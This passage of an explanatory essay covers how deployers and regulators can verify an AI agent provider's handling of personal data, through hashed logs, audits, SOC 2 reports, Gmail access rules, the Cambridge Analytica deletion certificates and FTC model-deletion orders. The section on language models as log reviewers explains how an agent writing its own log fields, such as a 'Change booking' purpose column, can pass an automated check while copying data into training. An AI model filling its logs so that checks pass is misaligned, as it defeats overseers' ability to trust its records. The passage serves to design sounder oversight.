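With 128 random bits, guessing is hopeless for anyone who doesn't know *s*. The company knows it, so it should delete *s* when it deletes the email. It could first give a copy to the user, but not to the companion, as a receipt. The user could later prove that the entry referred to this email, while the company could no longer recover anything from the hash.

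Merkle trees need the same precaution. In the check of entry 5, the verifier received *a*₆, the hash of the neighbouring entry, which might concern another customer. Log entries follow a fixed format and are easy to guess, so each one needs its own random number. The random numbers also make it possible to delete entries from a log that nobody is supposed to change. The company keeps the entries outside the tree and deletes an entry's text and random number when it is due for deletion. The hash stays in the tree, so all the other proofs still work.

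Redaction is simpler, but it removes evidence along with the personal data. If the log shows that the agent sent the hotel "special request: [removed]", a verifier can't tell whether the request mentioned insulin. Field names left in the log can still reveal personal data. An entry showing that the agent read a field called "medical need" reveals that somebody on the booking has one.

The company could also encrypt the detailed entries with a separate key for each task and destroy each key after, say, 60 days. But the auditor would then have to read the entries before their key was destroyed. If a program copied the December email into a training set in March, an auditor who found the March entry could no longer read the December entries to see where the text came from.

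A reasonable compromise would be to keep the logged content for a month or two, and the records of times, purposes, destinations and deletions for much longer. This would support most checks on retention, but it would be weaker evidence of whether the agent needed what it read, because determining that requires the content.

### Language models as log reviewers

A busy agent service produces far more log entries than people can read. The AEPD argues that a company that automates its processing must automate its supervision at least as much. A short program can check some rules, for example by listing every saved copy with no logged deletion within 30 days. Other rules require judgement, such as a rule that the agent read no more than the booking required. Companies increasingly use language models to make such judgements, and may be tempted to let the models also decide which rules require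 judgement.

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) found that models are bad at deciding whether a fixed check can settle a condition or whether it requires judgement. Rhodes assembled 832 conditions from six sources, including the AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA and the rules for an AI agent, and had four models label each one. Their agreement was nearly perfect on clear cases, at 0.92 to 0.99 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance, but dropped to between 0.20 and 0.50 on regulatory text. Of 231 regulatory conditions, GPT-4o labelled 41 as checkable and Llama 3.1 labelled 145.

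On the agent's own rules, all four models too often classified a fixed check as sufficient. They made this mistake for 29 to 71 per cent of the rules that needed judgement. This is more dangerous than the opposite mistake, because a rule that a program appears to have settled never reaches a human reviewer. The exact figures are uncertain because only 24 rules needed judgement and a language model assigned the reference labels. The four models are also old, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later made the mistake for 92 per cent of these rules.

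Rhodes suggests that rules for agents look mechanical because they name fields such as "customer consent logged". The purpose column in the hotel log can make a purpose limit look mechanical in the same way. A model could turn the rule "use the email only to change the booking" into a program that checks whether the column contains "Change booking". That check would accept a program that copied the email into a training set and wrote "Change booking" in the log.

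Asking several models and keeping only the rules they all consider checkable is of limited help. On regulatory text, 97 per cent of these unanimous choices were correct, but on the agent's rules only 83 per cent were, because the models made the same mistakes. More detailed instructions increased the models' agreement but not their accuracy.

Rhodes therefore tests the check itself, using a procedure that accepts a check only if it reads fields that the agent can't write, responds when a tester changes those fields, and gives the same answer when a program rewords the record. This procedure rejects most of the bad checks but leaves more rules for a judge to settle. A check that reads the purpose column fails if the agent fills in that column, while one that reads a deletion time recorded by a separate database could pass. But the provider may run both the agent and the database, and could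 then write the fields that the agent can't.

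## Audits, certificates and regulators

An auditor with the right to inspect a provider's systems can compare the log with the machines that wrote it. If the log shows no copy of the hotel email in a training folder, the auditor can check the folder directly.

### What an auditor can see

The auditor can list the databases, file stores and backups in the provider's cloud accounts and compare their deletion settings with the promised retention period. Access rights show which employees and programs can open the agent's transcripts. If the training team's software has permission to read the transcript database, only company policy keeps the hotel email out of the training data.

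An auditor can also read the code that selects training examples. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) describes a way to test it. The tester opens an account, creates one record just before opting out of training and another just after, and runs the query that selects data for training. The later record should not appear in the results or in any batch export. Kota wants evidence from the query itself and from lineage records, which trace where each piece of data went, not just a confirmation message on the screen.

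Kota is writing for companies that test their own products, but an auditor could run the same test with a fake hotel confirmation. The test needs a handful of records, whereas the behavioural canaries needed hundreds, and the auditor doesn't have to wait for a new model. However, the auditor has to find every query that feeds a training run, including any that a research team may have of its own.

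Purpose depends partly on what people intended, and staff can explain intentions that stored data doesn't record. For example, an engineer can say why somebody copied a month of transcripts to another server. The engineer could lie, but messages and design documents from the time are harder to fake than an interview answer.

### Who pays and who sets the scope

Article 28 of the GDPR applies when one company processes personal data on another's behalf. Their contract must require the processor to supply all the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and to allow audits, including inspections, by the customer or an auditor the customer appoints. The travel company could therefore send someone to inspect its model provider. But a provider with thousands of customers can't host an inspection for each one, and it has to protect the other customers' data. It usually offers an outside auditor's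 report instead, and a small travel company lacks the bargaining power to insist on more.

That report is often a SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the firm tests whether the controls worked over a period. Every SOC 2 covers security. The company decides whether to add confidentiality or privacy, and writes the system description that the auditor examines.

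An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a working system for managing information security risks. An ISO 42001 certificate does something similar for managing AI. Both concern how the company runs its processes, and an auditor can grant either without tracing any individual email.

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a regulator can demand information, carry out audits, and get access to premises and equipment, all without a contract.

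| Type of check | Who normally pays | What is in scope | Period covered | Does it examine training pipelines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 28 audit | The customer, unless the contract says otherwise | Processing for that customer | Whatever the contract allows | Only where the customer's data might enter them |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The provider | The systems and criteria the provider selects | Usually 3 to 12 months, already past | Only if the system description includes them |
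| ISO 27001 certificate | The provider | A management system, within limits the provider defines | Three years, with yearly visits | Rarely in any detail |
| Regulator's inspection | The public | Whatever the regulator considers necessary | Any period for which records survive | Yes, if the regulator asks and has the expertise |

A provider could hold a valid SOC 2 report and a valid ISO certificate while its research group trained on customers' mail, if the research systems were outside the scope of both audits. A deployer should therefore read the system description before the auditor's opinion, because the opinion is no evidence about training if the description doesn't cover it.

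The companion has no Article 28 rights because she isn't the provider's customer. She can complain to a regulator, which then decides how far to investigate.

### The accusations against Delve

Buyers tend to relax and move on once a vendor hands over a SOC 2 report, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. But in 2026, a group of anonymous customers accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining such reports, of faking them.

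DeepDelver (2026), a group that investigated the company Delve, alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and that the audit firms simply signed them. It also alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. One customer could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any of the work. By the group's count, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical.

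Nobody has proved these accusations to the standard of a court or regulator, and DeepDelver itself reports that Delve denied them. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator has quietly dropped the company, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Some repetition would be innocent, since small companies that use the same software will have similar controls and auditors reuse standard wording.

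Still, a buyer who received only one of those reports had little chance of noticing anything wrong. People saw the pattern when a leaked spreadsheet let them compare hundreds of reports. Professional rules forbid the party that sets up the controls from judging them, but a buyer can't tell from the report whether anyone followed those rules. Even when everyone does, the audited company hires the auditor and supplies most of the evidence.

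### How many records to check

No auditor can read every record, so most audits rely on samples. Suppose the provider misuses a share *r* of its records, and an auditor who opens a misused record always recognises it. The chance that *n* random checks all miss the misuse is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If the provider misuses one record in 1,000, an auditor who checks 1,000 records has about a 37 per cent chance of finding no misuse, and one who checks 3,000 has about a 5 per cent chance. As a rule of thumb, an auditor needs about 3/*r* checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case, where *r* is the share of records misused.

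The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the company, since 3,000 checks are about as informative for a billion records as for a million. But a clean result from 3,000 checks only makes it unlikely that the misused share is above 0.1 per cent. A provider that handles 100 million emails could get that result even if it had misused up to 100,000 of them. If the hotel email is the only misused record in a store of a million, 3,000 checks have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it.

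Auditors also fail to recognise some of the misuse they examine. A transcript in a folder called "evaluation" may look legitimate to an auditor who doesn't know that the evaluation team passes its files to the training team. If the auditor recognises misuse only half the time, *r* in the formula becomes *r*/2, and 3,000 checks have about a 22 per cent chance of detecting no misuse when the true rate is 0.1 per cent.

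All of this assumes that the auditor samples from the full set of records. If the provider supplies the list and leaves out the research team's server, the listed records may contain no misuse, and the auditor will then miss the problem even after checking every one. Even if the provider omits only nine-tenths of the misused records, the rate of misuse on the list falls to about 0.01 per cent, and an auditor who checks 3,000 records will miss it 74 per cent of the time.

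This can happen even when the provider is honest, because a team may have forgotten a server. NCC Group's reviewers had a similar problem at Google, where they had to take the company's word for which programs handled raw user data.

An auditor can make omissions harder by building the list from sources that the audited team doesn't control, such as the cloud company's invoices. A bill for 400 terabytes of storage doesn't match a list that accounts for only 250. The auditor should also have the provider commit to the list, for instance by publishing a hash of it, before drawing the sample. Otherwise someone can alter the chosen records before the auditor checks them.

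An auditor who starts from the provider's records can test whether those records are proper, but can't find a record that nobody listed. So it also helps to send 50 test emails through the agent and ask staff to account for every copy of each one, which can reveal a missing data store. Because large-scale misuse usually comes from a program, spending a few days reading the code that assembles training data may be worth more than checking another 10,000 random records.

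### Google's rules for apps that read Gmail

Google already limits the purposes for which apps can retrieve email from Gmail. Developers may request access only for approved uses, which include automating travel itineraries. They may not request more data than their current features need, and Google's policy forbids attempts to "future proof" access. Once an app has the data, the "Limited Use" rules apply.

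Those rules cover most of the uses of the hotel email discussed at the start. An agent can use it to move the booking if booking is a visible and prominent feature of the app. The developer can also use it to improve such a feature, but not for advertising or lending decisions. Employees may read the email if the user has agreed to let them view that specific message, if the law requires it, or if it is necessary for security, which includes investigating a bug. The developer may not use the email to train any AI model except the user's own personalised one.

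The policy is far more precise than "we use your data to improve our services", but it leaves gaps for the user's partner. An employee can read about her medical need with the user's consent rather than hers, and a model personalised for the user could still learn that she takes insulin. The policy also applies to developers who request access from Google, so Google's own handling of Gmail depends on its separate privacy terms.

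To support the rules, Google's own reviewers consider whether an app misuses the data, which Google says takes several weeks for the most sensitive permissions. Apps that store data from those permissions on servers, or send it through them, also need an outside security assessment, according to Google's *Restricted scope verification*. The assessment follows CASA, a standard from an industry group called the App Defense Alliance.

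The assessment verifies that an app can handle data securely and delete it when a user asks, according to Google's *Security Assessment*. Developers must repeat it every year, and Google decides how thorough it must be. At the higher of the two levels in the App Defense Alliance's *Assurance Levels*, a laboratory tests the app, the infrastructure it runs on and the places where it stores user data. This is a clear improvement on an earlier route, which let developers meet some requirements with existing certificates and their own statements, according to the App Defense Alliance's *Step 1*.

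But the laboratories don't test whether a developer keeps to the permitted purposes. In 2023 the alliance cut its list from 134 requirements to 73. One of the items it removed corresponds to specifying the purpose of data collection, according to *CASA*, a guide to the standard by the security company Fluid Attacks. The App Defense Alliance's *Update 03-29-2023* (2023) explains that the item was "not a testable requirement" and belonged in a legal and compliance review.

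The same update dropped three requirements to search the app for hidden malicious code. The working group reasoned that such a search would mean reading the code line by line and could still miss something. Those decisions are sensible for an affordable security test, but they mean that an app could pass while a well-hidden function copied every hotel email into a training set.

The update did add a requirement for companies to classify their sensitive data and apply rules to each class, including retention rules. A laboratory could use that requirement to catch a developer with no deletion schedule, but it is less likely to catch one that has a schedule and makes an extra copy of the data.

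The alliance also has no finished assessment designed for AI applications. It was still developing one in May, according to the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026).

Google can cut off an app's access to Gmail without winning a court case first. This could end the business of a travel agent that depends on reading confirmations. But Google still has to find out about the misuse, and once an email has left Gmail, Google has hardly any better view of what happens to it than the user does.

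### The deletion certificates in the Cambridge Analytica affair

Facebook had rules of this kind for app developers, including a ban on selling or transferring user data. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz app to collect data from roughly 270,000 Facebook users and tens of millions of their friends. The friends had never used the app, so they were in much the same position as the companion. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by selling the results to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

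The US securities regulator, the SEC (2019), set out what followed in a complaint against Facebook:

- In December 2015, after a newspaper report, Kogan and Cambridge Analytica told Facebook that he had transferred personality scores. Facebook told them to delete the data, and Cambridge Analytica later said it had done so.
- In June 2016 Kogan certified that he had deleted everything. The same document revealed that he had also handed over names, birthdays, locations and page likes.
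- In April 2017 Cambridge Analytica certified that it had received this underlying data too, and that it had deleted it.

Kogan's certificate showed that the December account was false. Ten months later, Facebook received another certificate from Cambridge Analytica, which had given the same false account. According to the SEC, Facebook told reporters in 2017 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, although more than 30 of its employees learned of the transfer.

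Despite the certificates, other people or organisations still held the data, or models based on it, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, brought its own case, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019). The commissioners later adopted these allegations as findings. Phillips explains in *Opinion of the Commission* that they could do so because the bankrupt company never answered the complaint, so nobody tested the evidence at a trial.

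An outside audit didn't flag a problem either. Under a 2012 FTC order, Facebook had to obtain an assessment of its privacy practices every two years. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), a US privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the assessment. Kogan had finished transferring the data about two years earlier. Even when a company's controls work well, someone else may still hold data copied earlier, and an assessor who looks only at the controls will miss that copy.

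An AI provider that runs its own agent is better placed than Facebook was to know whether its deletion promises are true, because it controls many of the machines that hold the data. Facebook was relying on other people's word about computers it didn't control. The user, however, is in the same position as Facebook in 2016, with a written assurance and no easy way to check it.

### Orders to delete models

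A company that trains a model on data it should not have used keeps most of the benefit even if it later deletes the data. The FTC has therefore ordered some companies to delete the models as well.

The best-known case is Everalbum, a photo storage company that also developed face recognition. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about face recognition and kept photos after they deactivated their accounts. In 2021 the company agreed to delete any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with the biometric information it had collected, as Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) report. They describe this as apparently the first FTC settlement of its kind. But Phillips notes that settlements announced in July 2019 already required Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive to destroy algorithms derived from the Facebook data.

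Before the Everalbum order, Google had paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook had paid $5 billion for violating the 2012 order, but neither had to give up its algorithms, according to the JOLT Digest. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum order an "important course correction".

The FTC relied mainly on Everalbum's word to check compliance. The company had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and the FTC could demand further records and interview staff. That is stronger than Kogan's certificate to Facebook, which was between private parties, but it still doesn't prove that no copy survived. A copy would be easy to keep, because a model with two billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

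An order of this kind also requires the regulator to know which models to name. That was easy with Everalbum, whose face recognition obviously came from photos of faces. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, and nobody can tell by inspecting the model whether that text included a hotel email. If a regulator did establish that it had, the words "in whole or in part" would cover the entire model. A regulator probably wouldn't make a provider destroy its main product over one email, and providers know that. The threat is more credible against a company that trains on private mail as a category, as several companies had planned to do before they made commitments to the Data Protection Commission.

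### What makes lying expensive

The Cambridge Analytica affair came to light through an insider, not through any of the three deletion assurances. In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, who had worked for the consultancy, told newspapers what he knew, and Facebook publicly acknowledged the violation the day before they published their stories.

Training on private mail also requires many people to cooperate, including the engineers who build the pipeline and the managers who approve it. If 30 people know, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. Real colleagues act less independently because they share loyalties and fears, and Facebook's employees show that a group of 30 can stay quiet for a long time. EU law protects people from retaliation if they report breaches of data protection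 rules. In the United States, the Justice Department's fraud division plans a programme to encourage tips about business fraud (Appel, 2026, *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo*).

A tip is much more useful when somebody has the power to follow it up. A regulator that hears about a forgotten training server can demand access to it. Under the GDPR, a company that refuses risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, the same maximum as for breaking purpose limitation. For a provider with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €2 billion. Even a 5 per cent chance of being caught and paying the maximum would mean an expected cost of €100 million, a large sum to risk for data such as hotel confirmations.

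Actual penalties vary widely. Facebook's $5 billion penalty was about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue, and it paid another $100 million because, according to the SEC, it had described the misuse of user data to investors as merely hypothetical. Everalbum owed nothing unless it broke the order, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty*. Enforcement also depends on who is in government. The campaign group Public Citizen counted 205 corporate enforcement cases that the Trump administration had dropped or reversed by October (Jaeger, 2026, *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases*). A US provider that breaks a promise may reasonably think it is now less likely to be penalised.

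Audits make these threats more effective by forcing a company to be specific. A privacy policy can stay vague for years, but an auditor can ask the head of training data to list every source and sign the list. If the list is false, one surviving email or former colleague could later expose the signer. That gives the signer a strong personal reason to check, and checking may uncover the server the company had forgotten.
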